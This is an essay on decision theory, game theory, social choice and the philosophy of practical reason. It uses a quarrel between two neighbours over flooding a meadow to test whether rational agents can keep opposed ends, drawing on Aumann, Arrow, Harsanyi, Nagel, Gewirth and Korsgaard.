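Philosophers often defend transitivity with the money pump argument. Suppose someone finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, but prefers A to C. A trader can give them B for A, then C for B, and then charge a small fee to swap C back for A, leaving them with what they started with but less money. A locksmith could similarly make money from Ana and Ben by repeatedly charging her to open the gate and him to shut it. But neither of them has cyclical preferences. They lose money jointly, and could avoid this by agreeing not to hire the locksmith.

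One might conclude that decision theory vindicates instrumentalism, but that would be a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, points out that people who take decision theory to be about instrumental rationality alone can still believe that other rational requirements apply to ends. She also doubts that the standard axioms are general requirements of instrumental rationality, and argues that they bind only agents who want their dispositions to choose to be stable. If so, instrumental rationality permits even more than the theorem suggests. (Broome argued in 1991 that coherence cannot be all that rationality asks of preferences, but his reasons depend on how one describes the options.)

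### When opponents can compromise

Ben's preferences are exactly opposite to Ana's only if he ranks every lottery in reverse. Two people can rank all the outcomes in reverse and still agree about some lotteries. Suppose Ben still likes dry best and wet least, but the half-flooded meadow is worth 6 to him instead of 3. A coin toss between wet and dry is worth 5 to each of them, and the half-flooded meadow is worth 7 to Ana and 6 to Ben. Both prefer the half-flooded meadow to the coin toss, although they disagree about every pair of outcomes.

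Cavatorta and Rago (2026), in *Argumentation for Common Ground*, construct a similar case from a peace negotiation with two possible clauses. A hypothetical Israeli wants Palestinians to recognise Israel officially and opposes a freeze on settlement building, while a hypothetical Palestinian has the opposite view on both. Each ranks an agreement with only their favoured clause first and one with only the other's clause last. Both rank an agreement with both clauses second and one with neither third. Accepting both clauses is therefore better for each of them than deadlock, though each still opposes one clause and their ends still conflict.

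If preferences are exactly opposed, no such compromise exists, and game theorists represent the situation as a constant-sum game. Suppose the meadow has a lower gate and an upper gate. At night Ana can try to open one, and Ben can guard one. If Ben guards the gate Ana tries, it stays shut and the chance of a flood is 0.1. If he guards the other, she opens hers, and the chance is 0.8 for the lower gate and 0.4 for the upper gate, which lets in less water. The meadow ends up either wet or dry, so the payoffs always add up to 10. The table gives Ana's payoffs, and Ben gets the rest.

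| | Ben guards the lower gate | Ben guards the upper gate |
|---|---|---|
| Ana tries the lower gate | 1 | 8 |
| Ana tries the upper gate | 4 | 1 |

If Ana always tries the same gate and Ben works out which, he'll guard it and she'll get 1. She can do better by choosing at random. If she tries the lower gate with probability 0.3 and the upper gate with probability 0.7, her expected payoff is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1 when Ben guards the lower gate and 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.1 when he guards the upper one. Ben can't reduce this below 3.1 even if he knows her probabilities, as long as he doesn't know the result of the draw.

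Ben can do the same. If he guards the lower gate with probability 0.7, Ana gets an expected 3.1 whichever gate she tries, so he guarantees himself an expected 6.9. Von Neumann had proved in 1928 that in every finite two-player game of this kind, the most one player can guarantee equals the least to which the other can hold them, an amount called the game's minimax value. Ana and Ben could predict each other's strategies correctly and still have no reason to change their own.

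The value of 3.1 reflects how strong Ana's position is, not whether a wetland is worth having. If she repaired the upper gate so that it let in as much water as the lower one, the value would rise to 4.5, but the case for a wetland would be no better. Game theory gives each opponent a good strategy, and it would give them equally good ones if they swapped goals.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Joint loss can't occur in a constant-sum game, but it does in the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, devised the game in 1950. Albert Tucker supplied the story, in which the police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each a shorter sentence for giving evidence against the other. In the table, higher numbers mean outcomes a player prefers, and the first number in each pair is for the player who chooses the row.

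| | The other stays silent | The other confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Confess | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

As in the version described earlier, confessing is better for each prisoner whatever the other does, so two rational prisoners both confess and get a payoff of 1 each, instead of the 2 each would get if both stayed silent. Neither has made a mistake, and their beliefs need not conflict.

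The prisoners needn't be selfish. Each may be trying to get home to look after a sick child. But their aims are agent-relative, so the rule "look after your own child" gives each a different goal. If both cared only about the total payoff, silence would be better for each whatever the other did, since it would raise the total from 3 to 4 or from 2 to 3. If each gives the other's payoff some weight, but less than their own, and the two scales are comparable, silence becomes the better choice once that weight exceeds half the weight they give their own. At a weight of 0.6, for example, silence yields 2 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2 against 3 for confessing if the partner stays silent, and 1.8 against 1.6 if the partner confesses.

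Instrumentalists can also remove the loss without changing what anyone cares about. Hobbes's fine for breaking agreements does this, and repeated play can too. Suppose that after each round there is an even chance of another, and that each player stays silent until the other confesses and always confesses after that. A player who cooperates can expect two rounds with a payoff of 2 in each, for a total of 4. A player who confesses now gets 3 and can expect a total of 1 from later rounds, which also makes 4. If the chance of another round is greater than one half, cooperation is the better choice. It isn't the only rational way to play the repeated game, however, since a player who expects the other to confess every time should do the same. Repetition also doesn't help in a dilemma that occurs only once, for which Gauthier later offered a different solution.

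These solutions work because both prisoners prefer mutual silence to mutual confession. Ana and Ben share a preference of this kind about guards, but not about whether the meadow should be wet.

### Why rational people may have to agree about facts

Game theory allows rational agents to have opposed preferences, but it restricts when they can hold opposed beliefs. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann considered two people who start with the same prior, meaning the probabilities they assign before either has private evidence. They then learn different things and update their probabilities correctly. Aumann proved that if their new probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

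The proof is short. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ana's probability for an event is *q* and Ben's is *r*.

1. Let M be the set of possibilities that their common knowledge leaves open.
2. M divides into parts according to what Ana might have learned. Her probability is *q* in every part, since otherwise it would not be common knowledge that it is *q*.
3. The average of *q* over all these parts is *q*. So the prior probability of the event, given M, is *q*.
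4. Dividing M by what Ben might have learned shows in the same way that the prior probability of the event, given M, is *r*.
5. They have the same prior, so these are the same number, and *q* equals *r*.

Suppose Ana and Ben both start with a probability of 0.5 that the old gate will open properly. Ana then inspects the hinges and raises her probability to 0.8, while Ben inspects the wheel and lowers his to 0.4. When they tell each other these numbers, each learns something about what the other saw. Ana's evidence favours the gate opening by 4 to 1, and Ben's counts against it by 3 to 2. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given whether the gate will open, the combined odds are 8 to 3 in favour, and both should end up at about 0.73.

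This works because each person's probability is evidence for the other about the same fact, which isn't true of their utilities. When Ben tells Ana that a wet meadow is worth 0 to him, she learns what he wants, but this gives her no reason to think she has overestimated how much she wants a wetland. In the original example, they already agreed about the chance of a flood with the gate open and with it shut. Aumann's theorem could give them no further agreement, and because their preferences are opposed, agreeing about the flood is enough to set them against each other.

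Extending Aumann's theorem to Ana's and Ben's preferences requires assuming that there is a fact about whether wetlands are better than pasture, that Ana and Ben have the same prior about it, and that they want whatever they judge to be better. Their beliefs about which is better would then have to agree under the same conditions as any other beliefs, and so would their preferences. But neither the theorem nor the axioms require people to want what they judge to be better.

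Even factual beliefs don't have to converge if people start from different priors. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, contrast Aumann's theorem with models in which people have several connected beliefs, for instance about an event and about how far to trust a source. Two people can then update correctly on the same evidence and move further apart. The paper gives the example of the 2018 Senate hearing at which Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh testified. The share of Americans who were unsure whom to believe fell from 42 to 22 per cent, while belief in Ford rose from 32 to 45 per cent and in Kavanaugh from 26 to 33 per cent. The models show that good reasoning could have produced a pattern like this, though the figures don't establish that the viewers reasoned well.

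### Explaining differences of taste away

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed that people's tastes don't differ much. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which are the same for everyone and will still be there next year. They argued that when two people behave differently, economists should look for differences in prices, incomes, and the skills and habits people build up over time. For example, someone who has listened to a lot of music gets more out of another hour of it than a beginner does, even if both value musical enjoyment equally.

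On this approach, Ana and Ben may both want to enjoy the countryside. She has spent years learning to recognise marsh birds and he has spent them learning about cattle, so the same meadow gives them different amounts of the same enjoyment. This explains many differences well, and it keeps economists from inventing a new taste whenever they meet behaviour they can't explain. But it is hard to test, since one can always suppose some undiscovered skill or cost. Stigler and Becker thought it impossible to prove directly and recommended it for its usefulness.

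Even if Stigler and Becker were right that people share the same tastes, the conflict would remain. Ana would want her own enjoyment and Ben would want his, and they still couldn't both have the meadow. They would be in a practical conflict despite their shared tastes, like Francis and Charles. Stigler and Becker could show at most that lasting divergence is rarer than it looks.

The economist John Harsanyi wanted to compare how well off different people are, which Robbins had thought economists could not do. He used extended preferences, which are preferences between living in certain conditions with one person's characteristics and living in other conditions with another person's. For example, Ana might compare being herself beside a dry meadow with being Ben, with his upbringing and tastes, beside a wet one. If everyone had the same extended preferences, these preferences might provide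 a single scale for weighing her loss against his.

Harsanyi argued that everyone would have the same preferences if the options were described fully enough. Preferences have causes, such as upbringing and education, and anyone subject to exactly the same causes would have the same preferences. So if the options include all of these causes, nothing seems to be left to make people's preferences differ.

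Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, shows where this goes wrong. He imagines someone who cares about comfort and excitement, and who gives more weight to comfort with age. At age *t*, these preferences might be represented by

U = (*t*/100) × log(comfort) + (1 − *t*/100) × log(excitement).

Dividing U by *t*/100 gives another function, V, which represents the same preferences at every age, because the division only changes the scale at any given age. Suppose comfort is 100 and excitement is 10, so that their base-10 logarithms are 2 and 1. Between the ages of 20 and 80, U rises from 1.2 to 1.8, while V falls from 6 to 2.25. The rise in U doesn't show that the person would prefer to be old, since the fall in V would show equally well that they would prefer to be young. Age is a cause of the preferences in these functions, not one of the things the person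 has preferences about.

Harsanyi's argument confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. A complete science of psychology might supply one formula for working out everyone's extended preferences, but the formula would produce a different ranking for each set of causes. Broome would rather be an academic, with an academic's characteristics, than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's. He knows that he would value knowledge differently if he were a financial adviser, but he judges both lives by the values he has now, and so he prefers the academic's. He expects a financial adviser to prefer the other life.

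Another argument for shared extended preferences does not depend on causes. If I took on all of Ben's characteristics, nothing of my own personality would be left, so that life would be exactly as good for me as it is for Ben. The same is true of anyone else. So if rational, informed people always prefer the life that would be better for them, they all have the same extended preferences. Broome accepts all of this except the assumption that rational, informed people always prefer the better life. He thinks lives contain different sorts of goods, and no objective scale ranks every amount of one against every amount of another, so rational, informed people may weigh them differently.

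This seems right about the academic and the financial adviser, though it wouldn't satisfy someone who believes that only one thing, such as happiness, makes a life good. Broome is sure that we can compare people's wellbeing, but thinks we need something other than preferences to do it. Greaves and Lederman (2018), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the idea of an extended preference is easier to make sense of than others have supposed, but they don't think it offers a promising way to compare people's wellbeing either. Even a common scale would not by itself settle the quarrel over the meadow. If Ana learned that Ben would lose more from a wet meadow than she would from a dry one, she could still want the wetland, unless she also wanted to minimise the total loss.

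### Arrow's theorem and the three neighbours

If people's ends can't be made the same, they might still find a fair way to combine their preferences. The obvious method is to vote. If only Ana and Ben vote on wet or dry, they tie. Suppose a third neighbour, Clara, joins them, and they add the half-flooded meadow as an option. Ben has now decided that this is the worst of the three, since it is too wet for cattle and too dry for marsh birds.

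| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Wet | Half flooded | Dry |
| Ben | Dry | Wet | Half flooded |
| Clara | Half flooded | Dry | Wet |

Ana and Ben prefer wet to half flooded. Ana and Clara prefer half flooded to dry. Ben and Clara prefer dry to wet. Each pair of options has a majority winner, but the majorities form a cycle, so the group has no best option although each member has one. If the neighbours vote on one pair and then put the winner against the remaining option, the remaining option always wins, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the result. The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

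The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. He looked for a rule that turns the rankings of two or more people, over three or more options, into one complete and transitive ranking for the group. It should satisfy four conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings. This is the condition of unrestricted domain.
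- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- There is no dictator, whose preferences always become the group's.

Arrow proved that no rule has all four properties, so no rule with the other three can be certain to work whatever people want. A particular group may still avoid a cycle, and rational people can still decide some things together. The result also depends on using rankings alone. Adding up Ana, Ben and Clara's utilities would give a transitive ranking, but this requires measuring and comparing how strongly they care, and Robbins had rejected such comparisons.

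The condition of unrestricted domain matters most here because it allows people to have any ends whatsoever. The Scottish economist Duncan Black had already found in 1948 that majority voting works well if preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if we can arrange the options along a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. Ana's and Clara's rankings are single-peaked on the line from wet through half flooded to dry, but Ben's is not, because he likes both ends better than the middle.

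Suppose Ben now thinks the half-flooded meadow would at least feed some cattle, and ranks the options dry, half flooded, wet. Half flooded then beats wet by the votes of Ben and Clara, and beats dry by the votes of Ana and Clara, so the cycle disappears. With an odd number of voters, the winner is always the favourite of the median voter, here Clara. Ben still ranks dry first, and his ranking is now the reverse of Ana's. As List notes, unanimity would remove the problems of Condorcet and Arrow, but it isn't necessary.

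### What discussion did to people's rankings

Single-peaked preferences would help little if groups had them only by luck. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether discussion produces them. They thought that people who learn about energy policy, for example, might come to see the options as a trade-off between cost and cleanliness, with coal at one end, wind at the other and natural gas in between. Discussion would then have led people to agree that this trade-off is the issue, even if they still disagreed about which energy source to choose.

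Their data came from nine deliberative polls on thirteen issues, with 132 to 343 participants per poll. The organisers interviewed a random sample of the public and sent balanced briefing materials to those who agreed to take part. The participants then spent a weekend in small groups with neutral moderators, questioned panels of experts and politicians, and answered the original questionnaire again. The issues included electricity supply in Texas, the future of the monarchy in Britain and Australia, and an airport and tax revenue sharing in New Haven, Connecticut.

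For each issue, the researchers measured the largest share of participants whose preferences were single-peaked along any one line. This share would be two-thirds for the three neighbours before Ben changed his mind and 1 afterwards. Across the thirteen issues, it rose by 0.101 on average. It rose by an average of 0.134 on the ten issues that had received little or moderate public attention, and fell by an average of 0.006 on the three that people had already discussed a great deal. The largest increase was on revenue sharing in New Haven, from 0.515 to 0.803.

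People did not generally come to want the same thing. List and colleagues measured agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen participants have the same favourite option. This rose on only four of the thirteen issues and fell by 0.046 on average. In the poll for one Texas electricity company, it fell from 0.543 to 0.276 on the question of policies, while the share with single-peaked preferences rose from 0.374 to 0.496. These participants agreed less about what to do but saw the choice in more similar ways. This result is consistent with Habermas's view, since he did not expect discussion to give people the same final ends.

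There is some evidence that learning was responsible. On the issues where the researchers tested factual knowledge, the measure rose by 0.147 among those who knew more at the end and by 0.052 among those who knew less. An experiment in the New Haven poll also helps to rule out other explanations. Half the participants discussed the airport first and half revenue sharing. In both groups, most or all of the increase on revenue sharing came while that group was discussing it.

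The results are weaker evidence that discussion eliminates majority-vote cycles. On all thirteen issues, some option could already beat or tie with every other in a majority vote before the discussion began, so there was no cycle at the top to remove. The researchers argue that cycles become less likely as preferences approach single-peakedness. This is true in their simulations, but these polls could not show it directly. Their statistical tests are also rough, because the best line sometimes changed between the two questionnaires.

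More recent work suggests that it matters how people deliberate. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated groups whose members revised their preferences in response to one another. When members were strongly biased towards their own opinions, deliberation tended to create incoherent group preferences instead of removing them. Because this was a simulation, it doesn't contradict the polls, where moderators and balanced briefings may have kept such biases in check. But it is a reason not to expect the same benefits from every discussion.

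### Combining opposed tastes with different beliefs

Arrow's voters only rank options. Economists have also asked how a planner should combine the preferences of people who assign utilities to outcomes and probabilities to events. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if everyone's preferences, including the planner's, satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and the planner shares every unanimous preference, then the planner must maximise a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. His result assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Later theorists found that when people differ in both beliefs and tastes, a planner who maximises expected utility and follows every unanimous preference must generally adopt one person's preferences and ignore everyone else's.

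The trouble comes from what economists call spurious unanimity. When Ben mistakenly believed that opening the gate would keep the meadow dry, he and Ana both wanted it open, although she wanted the meadow flooded. No single set of probabilities would make both of them want it open, so one of them was going to be disappointed. A planner who opened the gate because everyone wanted it open would be relying on a disagreement about facts that happened to cancel out a disagreement about what they wanted for the meadow.

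Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, found that the problem can arise even when people have the same beliefs, if those beliefs are imprecise. In their example, two politicians consider a reform whose effects depend on which of two situations arises. The reform gives one politician a utility of 30 in the first situation and −70 in the second, and the other the reverse, while the status quo gives both 0. Both think the probability of the first situation could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. Neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because the reform has an expected utility of 10 for one politician if the probability is 0.8, and for the other if it is 0.2. If the planner averages their utilities, the reform is worth −20 in either situation.

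Kurata and Nakamura prove that a planner who always follows this kind of shared reluctance must disregard someone's tastes, unless everyone shares a single, precise set of probabilities. They recommend following unanimity only when people's tastes agree about the outcomes, which avoids the impossibility. This restriction is sensible, since agreement between people who want the same outcome can't come from opposed tastes that happen to cancel out. But it means the planner can rely on unanimity least when people's ends conflict.

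In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, Nakamura (2026) considers people who find some probabilities more plausible than others, and keeps the usual requirement that the planner follow every unanimous preference. The planner can then give everyone some weight only if there is at least one set of probabilities that everyone counts among the most plausible. Even a slight difference in what people find most plausible can force the planner to ignore someone. So although agreement about facts did nothing to reconcile Ana's and Ben's ends, it matters to anyone who wants to take both into account.

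Nakamura's theorem assumes that each person cares about some difference between outcomes to which everyone else is indifferent. Ana and Ben meet this condition if each cares about their own money as well as the meadow, but not if they care only about the meadow. They agree about the probabilities, so a planner can give weight to both, but must still decide how much. With equal weights on the original scales, the two options tie, as before. With a weight of 0.6 for Ana and 0.4 for Ben, the sum is 4 + 2*p*, where *p* is the chance of a flood, so the planner should open the gate. With the weights reversed, the planner should keep it shut, and the theorems allow either choice.

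## Attempts to derive shared reasons from agency itself, from 1970

Decision theory lets Ana and Ben keep their opposed ends as long as each of them is coherent, and Moore could not show from the meaning of "good" that an egoist contradicts himself. Three American philosophers, Thomas Nagel, Alan Gewirth and Christine Korsgaard, looked for the missing premise in the fact that even an egoist acts for reasons. They argued that anyone who acts has to accept reasons that other people share. If they were right, Ben would have to accept such reasons however unusual his ends were, because he has to act to pursue any end.

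### Nagel on other times and other people

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel starts with prudence. Suppose Ana will spend next spring in Italy. She will have a reason to speak Italian then, and she seems to have a reason to take lessons now, even if she doesn't feel like it. According to Nagel, this is because she sees the present as one time among others that are equally real. If she recognised only the reasons she has at the moment, she would be dissociated from her own future, as though nothing would really happen to her next spring.

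He makes a parallel argument about people, which goes roughly like this:

1. When Ana judges that she has a reason to do something, she accepts a justification for doing it or wanting it done.
2. She can also think of herself impersonally, as one person among others who are equally real. From that standpoint, she leaves out which of these people she is.
3. She must be able to make the same judgement about herself from that standpoint, and it must still include a justification for wanting the thing done.
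4. A purely agent-relative reason fails this condition. "Ana has a reason to promote Ana's happiness" doesn't justify anyone in wanting Ana to be happy until they add "and I am Ana".
5. So someone who accepts only agent-relative reasons accepts a justification from one standpoint and loses it from the other. Nagel calls this dissociation and compares it to solipsism, the belief that one is the only real person.

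Nagel concludes that reasons must be agent-neutral, so if Ana has a reason to want her headache to stop, Ben also has a reason to want hers to stop. As Korsgaard (1993) explains in *The Reasons We Can Share*, Nagel supports this with an everyday question we may ask someone who torments a stranger: "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" Nagel thinks the tormentor would resent such treatment as well as dislike it, and that resenting it involves thinking the other person has a reason to stop.

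The third step is the weakest. An egoist can agree that other people are as real as she is, and that each of them has a reason to promote their own happiness. When she thinks of herself impersonally, she loses only the justification for *wanting* Ana to be happy. She thinks this is right, because an agent-relative reason justifies only the person who has it. The comparison with prudence doesn't force her to say more, since she can care about next spring because she herself will be in Italy. She can also hate being tormented, and do all she can to stop it, without thinking that her tormentor has any reason of his own to stop.

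Nicholas Sturgeon published a detailed criticism of Nagel's argument in 1974, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nagel eventually abandoned the argument because of it. He retreated in stages, and in a postscript that Korsgaard quotes, he says the argument shows only that every agent-relative reason has an agent-neutral counterpart, and that the agent-relative reason may keep some force of its own. Ana's happiness would then give everyone a reason to promote it, and might give Ana an extra one.

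Nagel gave up more in *The Limits of Objectivity*, a 1979 lecture series available from The Tanner Lectures on Human Values (2024). There he says that people who accept an agent-relative reason in general terms need want something only when they apply it to themselves, which amounts to dropping the third step. He also says that denying agent-neutral reasons is consistent but not credible. His example is a man in hospital with severe burns who understands why his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, but asks how his groaning neighbour's pain could give *him* a reason to want the neighbour to have one. Nagel calls the question crazy, because the neighbour's pain is just as awful.

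Most readers will probably agree with him about the burns. But he admits that the badness of pain seems self-evident to him and that he has trouble finding anything more certain to support it. He is therefore left, much like Moore in 1912, with a principle he can't prove to an egoist.

Philosophers still disagree about whether Nagel's 1970 argument can be repaired. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he may have given it up too soon, while Powell, in *Revisiting Nagel on Altruism*, argues that any argument of its kind must fail. Rachels (2002) examined several arguments from Nagel's work for the claim that my reason to end my pain is a reason for everyone, and concluded that all but one fail completely.

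Thomas (2026), in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, tries to revive the argument with a thought experiment. Imagine a being who knows every fact, including what it is like to be each person, and who controls what everyone does. This being would have no reason to make person A favour A's interests over B's. Suppose it then enters A's mind and seems to learn that it is A. Because it already knew that A feels like A, Thomas concludes that it has learned nothing that could give it a reason to favour A. This inference seems hasty. If A's house is on fire, "that's my house" may add nothing to the list of facts, but it affects which way the person should run. An egoist thinks that reasons depend on who one is, but needn't claim that this is an extra fact about the world.

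Nagel's earlier and later views have very different implications for Ana and Ben. If the 1970 argument worked, Ana's reason to want a wetland would also be a reason for Ben, and his reason to want pasture would also be a reason for her. If they also agreed on how to weigh these reasons, they would agree about the gate, and their practical conflict would end.

Nagel's 1979 view does not resolve the conflict. In The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, he distinguishes, roughly, between desires that people simply have, such as wanting a pain to stop, and aims that they adopt. Someone who wants to play all of Beethoven's piano sonatas by heart has a reason to practise, but other people have little reason to care whether he does. Ana's wetland and Ben's pasture look like aims of this kind. Nagel thinks that everyone has a reason to care about other people's liberty and general opportunities, and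 that the pain of a frustrated ambition counts a little. So Ben would have a reason not to lock Ana in her house, but little reason to let her flood the meadow.

### Gewirth's argument from needs to rights

Gewirth (1912–2004) didn't ask anyone to take up an impersonal standpoint. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he tries to show that an agent who denies certain rights contradicts what she must believe simply because she acts for a purpose. Ana might reason like this:

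1. I am opening the gate to get a wetland.
2. So I think a wetland is good, at least by whatever standard led me to pursue it.
3. I can't pursue this purpose, or any other, without freedom and well-being. So I must have them.
4. So other people ought not to take them away from me. In other words, I have a right to them.
5. I have this right because I am an agent with purposes. So every agent with purposes has the same right.

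Freedom here means controlling what one does by one's own unforced choice. Well-being includes life, health and the other general conditions for acting successfully.

The fifth step is stronger than it may look. Ana might try to limit the right by saying she has it only because she is clever. But then she would have to admit that she would not have it if she were less clever. She would still need freedom and well-being just as much, and her claim in the fourth step rested on that need.

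The fourth step is much weaker. A burglar needs the homeowner to stay asleep, but he doesn't have to think that the homeowner *ought* to. Gewirth can reply that the burglar could give up burglary, whereas nobody can give up freedom and well-being and still act. He also argues by contradiction. Suppose Ana denies that others ought to leave her freedom and well-being alone. Then she accepts that others may take these from her, and so that she may end up without them, which contradicts her belief that she must have them.

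There is no contradiction in saying that Ana must have freedom to achieve anything and that Ben may take it away, if "may" means only that he breaks no rule that binds him. Similarly, Kalin's chess player must protect his king to win, though his opponent may attack it. Bernard Williams objected along similar lines in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that people who need freedom have a reason to resist interference, but don't have to lay down a rule about what others ought to do. Only someone who already thinks of himself as making rules for everyone has to choose between forbidding interference and permitting it. Alasdair MacIntyre had argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that people can claim rights only where social rules establish them, much as they can cash cheques only where there is money.

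Gewirth replies that the "ought" in the fourth step is not yet moral. Ana bases it on her own needs, and she isn't claiming that Ben has moral grounds for respecting them. This defends the fourth step but weakens the fifth. If Ana's "ought" expresses only what she needs from others, she has to grant that Ben needs the same from her, but she can grant this and still not care about his needs. If it gives Ben a reason, Gewirth has assumed what he set out to prove. Deryck Beyleveld answered dozens of objections on Gewirth's behalf in *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991), but this one still looks decisive.

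If the derivation worked, it would limit what Ana and Ben may do to each other. Ben could not injure Ana or lock her up to keep the gate shut. The derivation wouldn't usually settle what happens to the meadow, because both of them can be free and well whether it is wet or dry. It would if Ben needed the pasture to feed himself, because Gewirth gives priority to the goods that people need most in order to act, and Ana can act without a marsh.

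### Korsgaard on means and worthwhile ends

Korsgaard's first argument targets instrumentalism itself. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), she asks what it takes to break the rule that people should take the means to their ends. Suppose Ana has decided to mend the gate this week and knows that she must order hinges on Tuesday, but she spends Tuesday in the garden. If her end were whatever she most wanted at the time, she would have broken no rule, because on Tuesday she most wanted to garden. To say that she failed, we have to distinguish what she wants from what she has committed herself to. Korsgaard writes, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that "to will an end is to give oneself a law". She argues that Ana can't see her decision as a law unless she thinks there is a reason to mend the gate.

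The instrumental principle binds only people who already regard some ends as worth pursuing, so it can't be the only principle of practical reason. Sylvan notes in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* that Korsgaard, in her later work, treats the principle as just one aspect of a categorical requirement, which applies to people whatever their ends are.

The doubtful step is from being committed to an end to thinking it worthwhile. R. Jay Wallace objected in 2006 that people can pursue an end against their better judgement without seeing anything good in it. For example, a man might decide to ring his former wife at midnight, although he sees nothing good in doing so, and then not bother to look up her number. Like Ana, he fails to take the means to his end, but he doesn't think the end worth pursuing.

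Korsgaard could reply that he must have seen something in the idea when he decided to do it. This is probably true in most such cases, but it is hard to show that it always is. Her other explanation doesn't depend on his opinion of the end. If timidity, idleness or depression always diverted people from their ends, she says, they would never really will anything. Their desires would move them one after another, and there would be no agent. But one lapse at midnight doesn't put the man's agency at risk. As her critics point out, her argument gives people a reason not to fail constantly, but no reason to take the means on each particular occasion.

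Even if the argument succeeds, it does little to resolve the conflict between Ana and Ben. It requires each to regard their own end as worth pursuing, which both can do. If each means that their own end is the one most worth pursuing for anyone, they will contradict each other as well as get in each other's way.

### Enoch's question about why anyone should be an agent

Korsgaard develops the appeal to agency in *Self-Constitution* (2009), where she compares acting to building a house. A house is meant to give shelter, so a leaking house is bad by a standard that comes with being a house. She thinks acting is meant to make a person the unified author of what they do, and that people succeed in this only if they act on principles they could will as universal laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this approach Kantian constructivism. On this view, the principles of practical reason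 bind people because they are part of what it is to be a rational agent.

Korsgaard prefers this to saying that it is simply a fact that Ana ought to take the means to her ends. Ana could ask why she should apply that fact to what she does, and if we answered with another fact of the same kind, she could ask again. One reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that someone who asks this hasn't understood what it is for a fact to require an action.

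David Enoch asked a similar question about agency itself in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Suppose Korsgaard has shown that nobody counts as an agent without caring about a certain standard. Ben can answer that he is happy to be a "shmagent", who is just like an agent except that he doesn't care about that standard. Similarly, a builder could say he is making something that looks like a house but isn't meant to keep the rain out. Unless Ben has a reason to be an agent, learning what agents must care about gives him no reason to care about it. The objection also threatens Gewirth's argument, which relies on what people must accept if they are agents.

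Korsgaard answers that people cannot avoid acting, since even deciding to do nothing is an action. Luca Ferrero added in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009) that anyone who asks whether to be an agent is already deliberating, and so already exercising agency. Enoch replied in 2011 that being unable to leave a game doesn't give a player a reason to win it. Someone who had to play chess for life, for example, could still ask whether they had any reason to try for checkmate.

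The appeal to inescapability works best for the least controversial parts of agency. Ben can't avoid having some aims and taking some means to them, but he has no wish to avoid this. Ana needs him to act only on principles that everyone could share, and he seems able to act without doing so. Korsgaard would say that he still acts, though badly, just as a leaking house is still a house. But if Ben can be a bad agent, he can ask why he should be a good one, and the fact that he can't stop acting doesn't answer that question.

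### Whether reasons are public in the way meanings are

Korsgaard's argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's claim that nobody could have a language that only they could understand. If a word's meaning were private to me, using the word correctly would be no different from thinking that I had, so it would have no meaning. Reasons also set a standard that people can fail to meet. Korsgaard infers that reasons can't be private in principle either, and that people must therefore treat one another's reasons as having force for them. She thinks that Ana can't treat Ben's reasons as mere facts about him, just as she can't hear his words as mere noise if she understands his language.

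The last inference is too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between reasons whose force people can communicate to one another and reasons that are essentially shared. An essentially shared reason for one person to do something also gives everyone else a reason to help. Wittgenstein's argument supports at most the claim that reasons must be communicable. Ana can understand why Ben wants the gate shut without having any reason to help him shut it, just as she can understand a sentence without believing it.

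Korsgaard replies with an everyday example. A student asks a teacher for a meeting, the teacher suggests three o'clock tomorrow, the student has a dentist's appointment then, and they look for another time. Korsgaard thinks each treats the other's engagements as reasons in a decision they are making together. In her 1993 essay, she makes a related point about victims. If Ben's reason not to twist Ana's arm belonged only to him, like a climber's reason to go up Kilimanjaro, then when he twisted it Ana could observe that he was being irrational, but it would be none of her business. Victims are clearly entitled to complain, so Korsgaard concludes that the reason belongs to both people.

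This is a difficulty for someone who thinks Ben has such a reason and that it is agent-relative, as Nagel came to suggest. It is less of a difficulty for an egoist, who doesn't think Ben has this reason at all, and who can arrange meetings by treating other people's appointments as obstacles to work around. Korsgaard admits in a note that her 1993 argument is incomplete, because it explains what follows if one recognises the other as a person but not why one must do so.

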